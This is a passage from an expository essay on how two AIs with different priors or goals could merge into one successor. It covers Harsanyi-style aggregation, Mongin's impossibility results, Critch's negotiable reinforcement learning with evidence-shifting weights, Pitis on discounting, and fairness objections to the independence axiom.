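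A version of the safe with only two states shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose one of the two guesses must be right. Red gives its own guess a probability of 0.9 and Blue's 0.1, and Blue does the opposite. An act gives Red x₁ utils and Blue y₁ if Red's guess is right, and x₂ and y₂ if Blue's is. The reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem applies to acts as well as lotteries, provided the AIs have coins that they both trust. So a successor that respects their shared preferences has to rank acts by a weighted sum of their expected utilities:

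w(0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂) + (1 − w)(0.1y₁ + 0.9y₂).

If w is ½, a util for Red counts nine times as much as a util for Blue when Red's guess is right, and one ninth as much when Blue's is right. But Savage's axioms give the successor a single utility function for both states, so it has to trade Red's utils against Blue's at the same rate in both. Its own probabilities can't make the rates differ, because the probability that Red is right multiplies x₁ and y₁ alike. The same problem arises for any w strictly between 0 and 1, since the rate when Red is right is always 81 times the rate when Blue is right.

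The only remaining option is to set w to 0 or 1, which makes the successor a copy of Blue or of Red. The strong Pareto condition rules that out too, since a copy of Blue would ignore an improvement for Red that left Blue no worse off. If the AIs had the same prior, the two rates would be equal and Harsanyi's theorem would apply. If they had the same goals, they would have no utils to trade, and a successor with a weighted average of their priors would satisfy every condition.

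The proof fails if the successor's utility can depend on the state. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* confirmed that the impossibility disappears if utility can vary between states without restriction. The successor could then give Red's utility more weight in the states that Red thought likely. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later proposed a policy based on this idea. But the successor's preferences would no longer determine its probabilities, because doubling a state's probability and halving every utility in it would leave all the successor's choices the same. When Mongin added axioms that determine the probabilities, a more limited impossibility returned, under stronger technical assumptions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) similarly found that when utilities vary with the state but can still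 be identified, two agents can reach an acceptable compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Dai would drop the requirement that the successor obey the axioms. According to *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997), most economists and philosophers who discussed the theorems preferred to drop unanimity instead. They usually reasoned that rationality is indispensable, so the Pareto principle must be at fault. Mongin argued against the principle more directly, without assuming that the group should satisfy the axioms.

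Mongin imagined an international organisation that might pay for a bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the country's people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring enough goods and visitors to end it. The rest treasure it and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups disagree about both what should happen to the old way of life and what the bridge would do to it. Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that it gives the organisation no reason to build. The organisation can learn only from people's reasons for wanting the bridge, and those reasons conflict.

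Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a similar case with numbers. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who expects to win with probability q values the duel at q − 5(1 − q), which is positive if q is above 5/6. If both are 85% confident of winning, each has an expected utility of 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4. Anyone who gives the two men equal weight will therefore want to stop the duel, whichever man they think is the better shot.

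Dai's safe has the same structure. If it stays shut, Red and Blue get 2 utils each, or 4 in total. If both try their guesses, at most one will be right, so together they give up 4 utils for contents worth 3. If there were a free way to learn the combination, both would prefer to leave the safe shut and bet their dollars against each other. The winner would have 4 utils, so each would expect at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The safe attracts them mainly because it lets them back their own opinions. The successor that keeps the two dollars looks sensible to an outsider who weighs Red and Blue equally.

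### Weaker rules of unanimity

Gilboa and colleagues replaced the Pareto principle with a condition that covers only acts for which everyone assigns the same probability to every outcome. If all the individuals are indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. They proved that a group meets this condition if and only if its probabilities are a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of their utilities. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

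One part of the proof concerns an event that everyone gives a probability of ½. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of ½. The rest of the proof extends this constraint to show that the group's probability for every event must be a combination of the individuals' probabilities.

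The theorem supports the recipe that Dai proposed in July 2008 and rejected in September. Red and Blue disagree about the lock, so the restricted condition doesn't apply, and a successor that averages their priors can leave the safe shut without violating it. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa defended averaging in 1968. He noted that all the experts on a panel may prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favour another, and he thought it right to follow the averages.

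But averaging gives different results depending on when it happens. Suppose Red and Blue merge, and the successor then learns that Red's guess is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its probability for Blue's guess rises from 0.45 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the AIs learn the same fact before they merge, Red still gives Blue's guess almost no chance and Blue still gives it 0.9, so the average is 0.45. Buchak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Groupthink* that groups should update by Bayes' rule just as individuals should, and took this as a basic constraint on how to combine beliefs. A merger can satisfy this constraint by averaging once and updating from then on, but its timing will still affect what the successor believes. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) mention in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* a result by Franz Dietrich that yields a weighted geometric average instead,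 which avoids the discrepancy.

Private information causes a different problem. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn that they know contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Each sees only their own ball, then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other ball is probably black, and so gives "even" a probability of only 0.1. If both people say "odd", an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. But because the two people agree, averaging their probabilities would still give "even" only 0.1.

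Pivato and Tchouante point out that the restricted condition has the same weakness, since people may assign an event the same probability only because each lacks information the other has. They also object to using one theorem to settle both a group's beliefs and its values, because what the group should believe depends on evidence, while how it should weigh its members' interests is an ethical question. Their own unanimity condition uses events such as the value of a distant digit in the decimal expansion of an unknown quantity. Even people with very different beliefs about the quantity will assign each possible value of that digit a probability close to 1/10. If the group respects unanimous preferences about bets on such digits, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the condition doesn't determine the group's beliefs.

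Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test for deals. Everyone affected must prefer the deal, and there must be a single belief that would lead all of them to prefer it if they shared it, even if nobody actually holds it. Suppose Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each, bet their dollars on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to finish with about $1.33. The bet fails the test because no shared belief could make it attractive to both. A deal can pass when an inventor who is 90% sure of success sells half her profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30%. The deal moves risk to the party better able to bear it, and both would still want it if they shared either person's belief.

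Red and Blue's plan also fails this test. A shared belief would make both guesses worth making only if it gave each a probability above 2/3. The same obstacle prevents any orthodox successor from trying both.

### What if the group's beliefs are less precise?

A group could try to keep unanimity in full and relax the axioms a little by admitting that it doesn't know the exact probabilities. Economists have studied agents who accept a set of probability distributions and prefer one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Their preferences are incomplete, since which act is better may depend on the distribution. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of such agents can respect unanimity and give everyone positive weight only if their sets have at least one distribution in common. If Red accepted probabilities of rain from 0.4 to 0.6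 and Blue from 0.5 to 0.7, the group could use those from 0.5 to 0.6.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that this solution is fragile. Nakamura's agents regard distributions as more or less plausible. Each agent gives every distribution p a number c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The agent counts act f as at least as good as act g if, for every p,

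expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

An implausible distribution can therefore block a preference only if it favours g by a wide margin.

The theorem assumes that each individual cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. If the group respects unanimity, its utility function must again be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. For any distribution, the group's number must also be at least as large as each individual's number multiplied by that individual's weight. The group must have a most plausible distribution, for which its number is 0, so that distribution must also be among the most plausible for every individual with a positive weight.

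So if Red's single most plausible probability of rain is 0.50 and Blue's is 0.51, the group has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise. Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable weakening of unanimity would avoid this. The result matters for Dai's argument because these preferences can violate completeness, transitivity and independence, yet a successor that has them can't respect two principals whose most plausible beliefs differ. To respect both, a successor has to break the standard axioms in a way that lets each principal's interests count for more in the states that principal thought likely. These successors can't do that because their utilities are the same in every state.

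### Judging for others and signing for oneself

The objection to spurious unanimity is most persuasive when a planner chooses on behalf of other people. Two men's incompatible predictions don't give a government a reason to permit their duel. Mongin treated what people may decide for themselves as a separate question. He thought that citizens' unanimous decisions draw their authority from a different principle, democratic sovereignty, and that spurious agreement is some trouble for that principle but not enough to discredit it.

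Two AIs considering a merger are more like the citizens than like the planner. Red compares 2.7 utils with 2, using its own probabilities. Learning that Blue wants to try both guesses for reasons incompatible with Red's gives Red no reason to accept 2, because Red already believed that Blue was wrong. The AIs also cannot leave the successor's beliefs for later inquiry, as a theorist of social welfare can, because they have to give the successor some prior before they agree to merge.

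If we applied Mongin's argument to bargains, we would also have to reject too many of them. He extended it to cases without uncertainty, in which people support a project because they value different consequences of it. But people with different goals usually reach agreements this way. The paperclip AI and the staple AI both accept a coin toss because each hopes for a different result, and that is no reason for either to withdraw. Gilboa and colleagues limit their objection to beliefs because they hold that tastes can't be wrong, while at least one of two incompatible beliefs must be.

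However, the theorems require more of a successor than Red and Blue need in order to merge. They require it to agree with every preference the two AIs share, while Red and Blue need only that it leave each of them at least as well off as staying apart. Suppose merging saved each AI 1 util in bargaining costs. The successor that leaves the safe shut would then be worth 3 utils to each, more than the 2.7 from staying apart, so both would sign. They would still prefer a successor that tried both guesses, worth 3.7 to each. The theorems therefore show that an orthodox successor will often forgo something that both principals want. Whether the principals reject it depends on how much they disagree and how much they gain from merging.

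Some economists have made the same choice as Dai for groups of people. An earlier draft by Pivato and Tchouante (2022) describes work by Yves Sprumont, who kept the full unanimity principle and accepted that the group would no longer maximize expected utility. One motive was that a person's utility may depend on the state, which makes it hard to separate their beliefs from their values. Without that separation, it is also hard to tell which agreements are spurious.

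### Why the disagreement might last

Red and Blue know each other's opinions but, surprisingly, neither changes its mind. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In Mongin's urn example, two people converge after both announce "odd". Each realises that the other must also have drawn a white ball, and both switch to "even".

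If Red and Blue disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, merging would solve the problem. The successor could update their common prior on everything either of them knew. Red would then have no reason to insist on its original guess, because Blue's confidence would suggest that Blue had evidence Red lacked.

Dai ruled this out by stipulating that the guesses differ because the priors differ, which the standard theory allows. Gilboa and colleagues thought it self-evident that people's beliefs differ, and cited the large volume of trade in financial markets, but they didn't try to settle why they differ. The traders may have started from different priors, or they may have shared a prior and received different information without common knowledge of how that information works.

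It is less clear whether two advanced AIs would still be 90% sure of different combinations after sharing everything they knew about the lock. If some priors are more reasonable than others, at least one of the AIs should probably be less confident, and a smaller disagreement might not stop the merger. But ranking priors this way requires a standard that the axioms don't supply. The axioms alone give Red no more reason to adopt Blue's prior than Blue's goals.

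## A successor whose priorities shift with the evidence

No successor with one prior and one utility function for every state will try both Red's guess and Blue's, although both AIs want it to. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a successor must do to be Pareto-optimal when its principals hold different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) gave a shorter account of the same theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*. Two nations that can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave may race to build one each, so Critch wanted to make sharing more attractive to both.

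### Two models of the world, one policy

Each principal describes the successor's task with its own model. The model lists the states the world could be in, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and the probability that the successor will make each observation in each state. It also gives the principal's utility for every possible sequence of states. The principals may disagree about all of this, even which states there are. They need to agree only on which actions the successor can take, which observations it can receive, and how many steps it will act for.

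They then compare policies, each of which says what the successor will do after every possible history. A principal uses its own model to work out what it expects from a policy. The successor can choose between policies at random at the start, so the geometrical argument for principals with shared beliefs works here too, and it gives a lemma. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes

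w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, neither of them negative. Harsanyi's sum uses one set of probabilities throughout, whereas here E₁ uses the first principal's beliefs and E₂ the second's. (If one weight is zero, the policy may be Pareto-optimal only in the weak sense that no other policy is better for both.)

The weights stay fixed while the principals compare whole policies. They start to move when the successor carries a policy out. Suppose it makes a single observation, o, and then takes a single action, a. Each principal's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, so the weighted total contains one term for each observation:

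w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a].

The successor's action after one observation does not affect the terms for other observations, so the best policy maximizes each term separately. After seeing o, the successor therefore acts as if the weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o), which are each principal's original weight multiplied by the probability that principal assigned to o.

With more steps, the same reasoning applies backwards from the last step. At each step, the successor multiplies each principal's original weight by the probability that principal gave to all the observations so far, given the successor's own actions. It also updates each principal's model on those observations and uses that model alone to judge how well an action would serve that principal. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor and their ratio never changes, which gives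 Harsanyi's rule as a special case.

### Dividing a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will either halve a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know each other's opinions and don't want to change their own.

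Suppose the robot starts with equal weights of 0.5. If it sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving the cake scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and giving Bob everything scores 1.5, so the robot gives Alice the cake. If the cake is green, the figures are reversed and Bob gets it. This works like a bet between them on the colour, and before they know the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing.

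A robot whose weights stay fixed can't do this. If it puts weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, whatever the colour, then giving Alice everything scores 30r, sharing scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore always gives Bob the cake if r is below 1/3, always gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3, and always splits it if r is in between.

The remaining cases are ties. At r = 1/3, sharing and giving Bob everything score the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. It could share a red cake and give Bob a green one, but Alice would never get more than half. At r = 2/3, sharing ties with giving Alice everything, so Bob would never get more than half. Tossing a coin between these two tie-breaking robots is better than sharing but worse than the bet.

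| Arrangement | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always share | 20 | 20 |
| r = 1/3, with ties broken by colour | 18 | 29 |
| r = 2/3, with ties broken by colour | 29 | 18 |
| Fair coin between those two | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| All to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

The starting weights need not be equal, since any initial weight on Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces the same policy. But Alice and Bob must disagree strongly enough for the bet to be worthwhile. Someone who expects to win with probability p values the bet at 30p, which exceeds 20 only if p is above 2/3. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the robot's weights would still shift slightly after it saw the cake, but it would cut the cake in half.

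Agreements of this kind are open to the complaint about spurious unanimity, because Alice and Bob like the bet for incompatible reasons. The bet always produces 30 utils in total, whereas sharing produces 40. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects that such a bargain is socially suboptimal when the successor has better information than its principals. If the robot knew that both colours were equally likely, it would expect the bet to give each of them only 15. Pitis concludes that the principals' probabilities should be unified where possible. Critch would agree up to a point, since his theorem assumes that the principals still disagree after discussion has narrowed their differences as far as it can.

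Critch also listed several problems the theorem leaves open. Serving one principal and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't identify a deal that both would sign. Like Harsanyi's rule, it doesn't determine which point to pick on a straight stretch of the frontier, which was the difficulty with paperclips and staples. To fix this, Critch suggested altering the principals' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

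Another problem is that Alice can gain by lying about her beliefs. Suppose the weights start equal whatever she reports, and she pretends to think that both colours are equally likely. She still gets all of a red cake. But if the cake is green, the weights become 0.25 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob, and the robot shares it, because 0.7 × 20 = 14 is more than 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. By her real beliefs Alice expects 29, while Bob expects only 18, which is less than he would get from always sharing. The principals therefore need some way to check each other's beliefs as well as the successor's design. This may be easier for AIs that can let others inspect them than for people.

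### Trying both combinations

In Dai's case of the safe, the successor has to pay for the guesses before it has any evidence, so its weights are still ½ each. It judges Red's guess by Red's beliefs. If the contents would go to Red, the guess is worth ½ × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35. The best other use of the dollar would benefit only one AI, so it is worth ½ × 2 = 1. The successor therefore tries Red's guess, and it tries Blue's for the same reason.

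A successor that averages both the priors and the utilities would value Red's guess at ½ × 0.45 × 3 = 0.675. It discounts the guess twice, once because only Red would benefit and again because Blue doesn't believe in it. Critch's rule makes only the first reduction, because Blue's opinion of the guess doesn't affect how much Red expects to gain.

The shift in weights then determines who gets the contents. If Red's combination opens the safe, Red's weight becomes at least nine times Blue's, because Red gave that result a probability of 0.9 and Blue gave it at most 0.1. Red therefore gets the contents. Each AI expects 2.7 utils, the same as from staying separate, so any saving from the merger is a net gain. The starting weights matter more here than they did with the cake. If Red's is above about 0.57, the successor tries only Red's guess and spends the other dollar on Red too, so Blue would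 refuse to merge.

### One Bayesian with two hypotheses

The successor that tries both guesses looks like the irrational one Dai had in mind, but Critch used another description of it to prove the theorem.

Imagine a hidden variable B, which is 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂. If B is 1, the world works as the first principal's model says, and the first principal's utility function is the one to maximize. If B is 2, the same goes for the second principal's model and utility function. The successor never observes B directly. Its expected utility from a policy is then

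P(B = 1)E₁[U₁] + P(B = 2)E₂[U₂],

which is the weighted sum in the lemma. So a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals exactly when it is optimal for a single agent that is uncertain about B. Bayes' rule produces the shifting priorities. In the cake example, seeing a red cake raises the probability that B is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30 if B is 1 and nothing if B is 2, so its expected utility is 27, while sharing is worth 20 in either case.

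Described this way, the successor has a prior and a utility function, updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. It therefore satisfies the independence axiom, as every expected utility maximizer does. It also needs no special resolve to keep the bargain, because once it has seen a red cake, giving everything to Alice has the highest expected utility.

Critch called B "merely a fiction". It ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about what is worth pursuing, and he noted that many people would consider this a type error. Alice never proposed that her own utility function would be the correct one if the cake were red. Critch speculated that a person who approximately followed such a policy might experience the shift in priorities as discovering the answer to a moral question.

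### Utility that depends on the state

We can also leave B out and describe the successor in terms of the cake alone. After a red cake it would rather give everything to Alice than to Bob, and after a green one it has the opposite preference. Its utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on which state is true. Savage's axioms rule this out, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't.

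Mongin shows what each set of axioms implies about preferences among acts that give a lottery in each of several states. If an agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, each state s has its own utility function uₛ, and the agent ranks acts by adding up the values of uₛ across the states. This sum does not separate belief from desire. If we add an axiom that makes the ranking of lotteries the same in every state that matters to the agent, each uₛ becomes a probability multiplied by a utility function that all the states share.

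Whether Red and Blue have an acceptable orthodox successor depends on what counts as orthodox. They have none under Savage's axioms, and Dai's first two premises hold for the safe. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's looser axioms do allow one, which makes the first premise false. The looser standard is hard to dismiss as a technicality, because decision theorists have long held that state-independence is a poor assumption in general. Their usual example is a person whose states include "the agent lives" and "the agent dies". Money is worth less to this person in the states where they die, and it would be odd to call them irrational for that.

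The cake is a less natural example. Death changes what money can do for someone, but the colour of a cake doesn't change how good it is for Alice or Bob. The colour matters to the robot only because of the bargain. One could reply that the robot's outcomes should be "cake to Alice when it is red" and so on, but whether such redescriptions make the axioms too easy to satisfy is a separate dispute. If they are legitimate here, the case of the safe is more an objection to the method of combining beliefs and utilities separately than to expected utility itself.

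Making the successor's beliefs less precise would not achieve the same result as letting its priorities shift with the evidence. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups whose beliefs may be sets of priors. It adds to the usual Pareto principle a condition that the group may consider one act at least as good as another only if at least one member does. A group that meets both conditions can respect everyone's preferences only if all its members share a single prior. Critch's successor meets both conditions without a shared prior because its utilities may vary with the state. It meets the added condition because a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities can be at least as high for one act as for another only if at least one principal's expected utility is.

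### What the successor believes

The drawback is that the successor's choices no longer reveal its probabilities. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the successor weights Alice's utility at 0.45 when the cake is red and 0.05 when it is green, and Bob's at 0.05 when it is red and 0.45 when it is green. These four numbers determine all its choices, but we can split them into probabilities and utilities in many ways.

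On one reading, the robot gives a red cake a probability of ½ and cares nine times as much about whoever turns out to be right as about the other person. On a second, it gives a red cake a probability of 0.9, as Alice does, and cares about Alice equally whatever the colour, but cares 81 times as much about Bob if the cake is green as if it is red. On a third, it uses Bob's probability. All three robots would make the same choices in every situation.

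The construction with B selects the first reading, but neither Alice nor Bob assigns a probability of ½, and no evidence supports it. It comes from the weights, which the principals settled by bargaining. If Alice had bargained from a stronger position and secured a weight of 0.7, the robot's probability for a red cake would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Because this probability rises with Alice's bargaining power, nobody should treat it as an informed opinion about the cake.

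This problem also affects ordinary agents, to a lesser degree. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that we can replace an agent's probabilities p with any others, q, without changing its expected utilities, if we multiply its utility in each state by p/q and neither p nor q is zero in any state. Savage's theorem gives an agent unique probabilities only if we assume that its utility doesn't depend on the state, and the agent's choices can't establish that assumption.

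Baccelli adapts an example about currencies from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning 100 crowns if an event happens and winning 100 crowns if it doesn't. An observer who assumes a crown is worth the same either way infers that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2. But suppose a crown buys one mark if the event happens and half a mark if it doesn't. The person is then indifferent between winning 100 marks if the event happens and 50 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes a mark is worth the same either way, and that the person values money in proportion to the amount, infers a probability of 1/3.

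An ordinary agent has at least one description on which utility is the same in every state, and it is natural to prefer that one. Alice and Bob's robot has no such description, because its ranking of outcomes reverses with the colour, so we would need other evidence. Mongin discusses a method from the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, in which we ask what the agent would prefer if it held a given set of probabilities. The answers fix its utilities in each state, and its actual choices then fix its probabilities. Mongin doubted that an agent could always make sense of preferences based on beliefs it doesn't hold. But he also thought that accepting state-dependence without such a supplement would "take off the edge of the doctrine", meaning the Bayesian view he was trying to preserve.

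This matters more to outsiders than to Alice and Bob, who chose the robot's models and weights and so don't need to infer its probabilities from its behaviour. An outsider who tried to learn how common red cakes are by watching the robot bet could be badly mistaken.

### Running such an agent

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents act to earn reward, and the "negotiable" version pursues rewards on behalf of principals with different beliefs. The agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake with two goals. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping to an unintended neighbouring square.

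In the first run, no move slipped. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by frame 9 it had made eight successful moves. The first principal had been certain that all eight would succeed, while the second had given this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The odds had therefore moved about sixfold in the first principal's favour, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the lake was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later evidence could have restored the weight, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. A principal that signs such an agreement should therefore be very careful about treating any outcome as impossible.

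Desai and colleagues then estimated how the losing side would see its prospects by running 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path, in a world that matched the losing principal's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal's expected reward fell as soon as the agent slipped. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties may then be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals in the experiment couldn't end it, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether such agreements would last. In the mergers that Dai described, principals hand over everything they own, which leaves the loser little to withdraw. The danger is greater for nations or companies that share an AI system, because they would keep their own resources.

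### Principals who differ in patience

Principals may also differ in how much they care about the future, even if they agree about every probability. Pitis showed that this difference, too, requires a successor whose weights change over time.

The example is an agent that wants both to play and to work. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, and play loses half its value with each day of delay. A day of work gives 0.3, and work loses only a tenth of its value per day. If we add up the two kinds of value, working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent applies the same weights afresh each day, it always faces the same choice and plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

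Pitis's theorem generalizes this. Suppose the successor's combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, are indifferent whenever every principal is, and give every principal some influence. Suppose they are also dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. If the principals can have any time preferences, no single ranking of future plans that ignores the past can meet all these conditions. This is because some pairs of plans matter to only one principal, and the successor must discount the future over those pairs exactly as that principal does. The conditions can therefore hold only if all the principals have the same discount factor.

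The remedy closely resembles Critch's, except that it gives each principal priority at the times that principal cares about most, rather than in the states that principal thought likely. After each step, the successor multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor, so it has to remember only one extra number for each principal. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working forever is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work, as planned.

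This successor satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but it violates a common assumption in reinforcement learning that rewards are Markovian, which means they depend only on the current state and action. The agent is in the same situation on the second day as on the first, but it values play less because of what has already happened.

A drawback of dynamic consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. That may suit two AIs that merge once and want the deal to hold, but it is less attractive for a system that serves successive generations of people. Pitis suggests letting the accumulated weights gradually give way to current preferences. In one version of the example, the agent gradually comes to want a day of play every ten days. By the first day's standards, following the original plan forever is worth 3.20, and ignoring past preferences altogether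 is worth 2.64. With a moderate rate of forgetting, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.11.

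## Fairness and the independence axiom

The paperclip AI and the staple AI want a coin toss because each can veto the other's favourite. But someone with nobody to bargain with may also want a toss, because it is fair. If that preference is reasonable, a successor that strictly prefers a fair toss to either sure outcome may not be irrational, and the independence axiom may be too strict even for individuals.

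### One treat and two children

In 1967 Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi's theorem. A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it, and is indifferent about who gets it. It can give the good to the first person outright or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Independence implies that the two policies are equally good, because the toss only mixes outcomes that are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second person a chance.

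Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving the kidney to one of them, but this judgment conflicts with independence. Bradley and Stefánsson trace the conflict to a weaker condition, State Dominance, which holds that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the world turns out. Whichever way the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, and the planner considers those two outcomes equally good. State Dominance therefore implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the kidney to either patient.

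An example that the economist Mark Machina published in 1989 suggests that the conflict between fairness and independence isn't limited to planners who act for two people. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Benjamin loses the toss, reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. Machina expected her to reply that he had had his chance. She is one person with one set of preferences, and few people would call her confused.

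Some reasons for drawing lots are compatible with independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, which puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. An expected utility maximizer can accept the concern about partiality, because a biased crew would choose different victims than a lottery would. But equal footing is a reason to draw lots even if the crew is impartial, and that reason conflicts with independence.

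### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that the sure thing principle applies to social decisions just as it does to individual ones. He argued that anyone who finds a sum of utilities too inegalitarian should keep the axioms of rationality and reject his own assumption about how social preferences depend on individual preferences.

He also argued that even if lotteries had some moral value, an official one would be unnecessary, because the accidents of birth and life already give everyone a chance. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". In one of his examples, a government uses genetic engineering to reallocate people's genes at random. Most people would agree with him that this is no better than leaving everyone's genes as they were.

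Epstein and Segal reply that a planner who values fair chances can agree with Harsanyi about the genes. After the natural lottery, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, just as Benjamin no longer has an equal claim to the treat, so a second draw would make things worse. Epstein and Segal think it is stranger to be indifferent to the reshuffle, as a utilitarian must be.

Their reply requires the planner to remember who has already had a chance. They illustrate this with a planner who allocates one indivisible unit of health and two units of money between two people. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The planner ranks lotteries by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected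 utility of 7 and the product is 49.

Suppose the first person wins the health. If the planner ignores the toss, it will give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. If it still counts the half of the lottery that didn't happen, splitting the money scores 7 × 7 = 49 and giving it all to the loser scores 6 × 7.5 = 45, so the planner splits the money as originally planned.

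People often choose as if they ignored the toss. *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, describes a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option that gave people fair chances beforehand, then switch afterwards to the one with the fairer result. The researchers then tested whether subjects would plan for the switch or commit against it. Subjects seemed to differ, but the results suggested that the most common attitude was a consistent preference for applying simple moral rules.

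Harsanyi's point about natural lotteries applies to some mergers. When neither AI knows which goal will be easier, the evidence still to come gives each a real chance, so they may not need to flip a coin. But in Dai's first case, the staple AI already knows that its goal has the worse prospects. It has already lost the natural lottery and, unlike Benjamin, it can still refuse to merge.

### A geometric average of utilities

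Machina's mother violates independence in one situation, but a broader definition of rationality needs a rule that covers every choice. In 2022, the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed such a rule, which he called geometric rationality.

The rule starts with a set of utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To evaluate a lottery, we work out its expected utility under each function in the ordinary way, then take the weighted geometric average of the results. With two functions, the value of a lottery L is

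(E[U₁])^w₁ × (E[U₂])^w₂,

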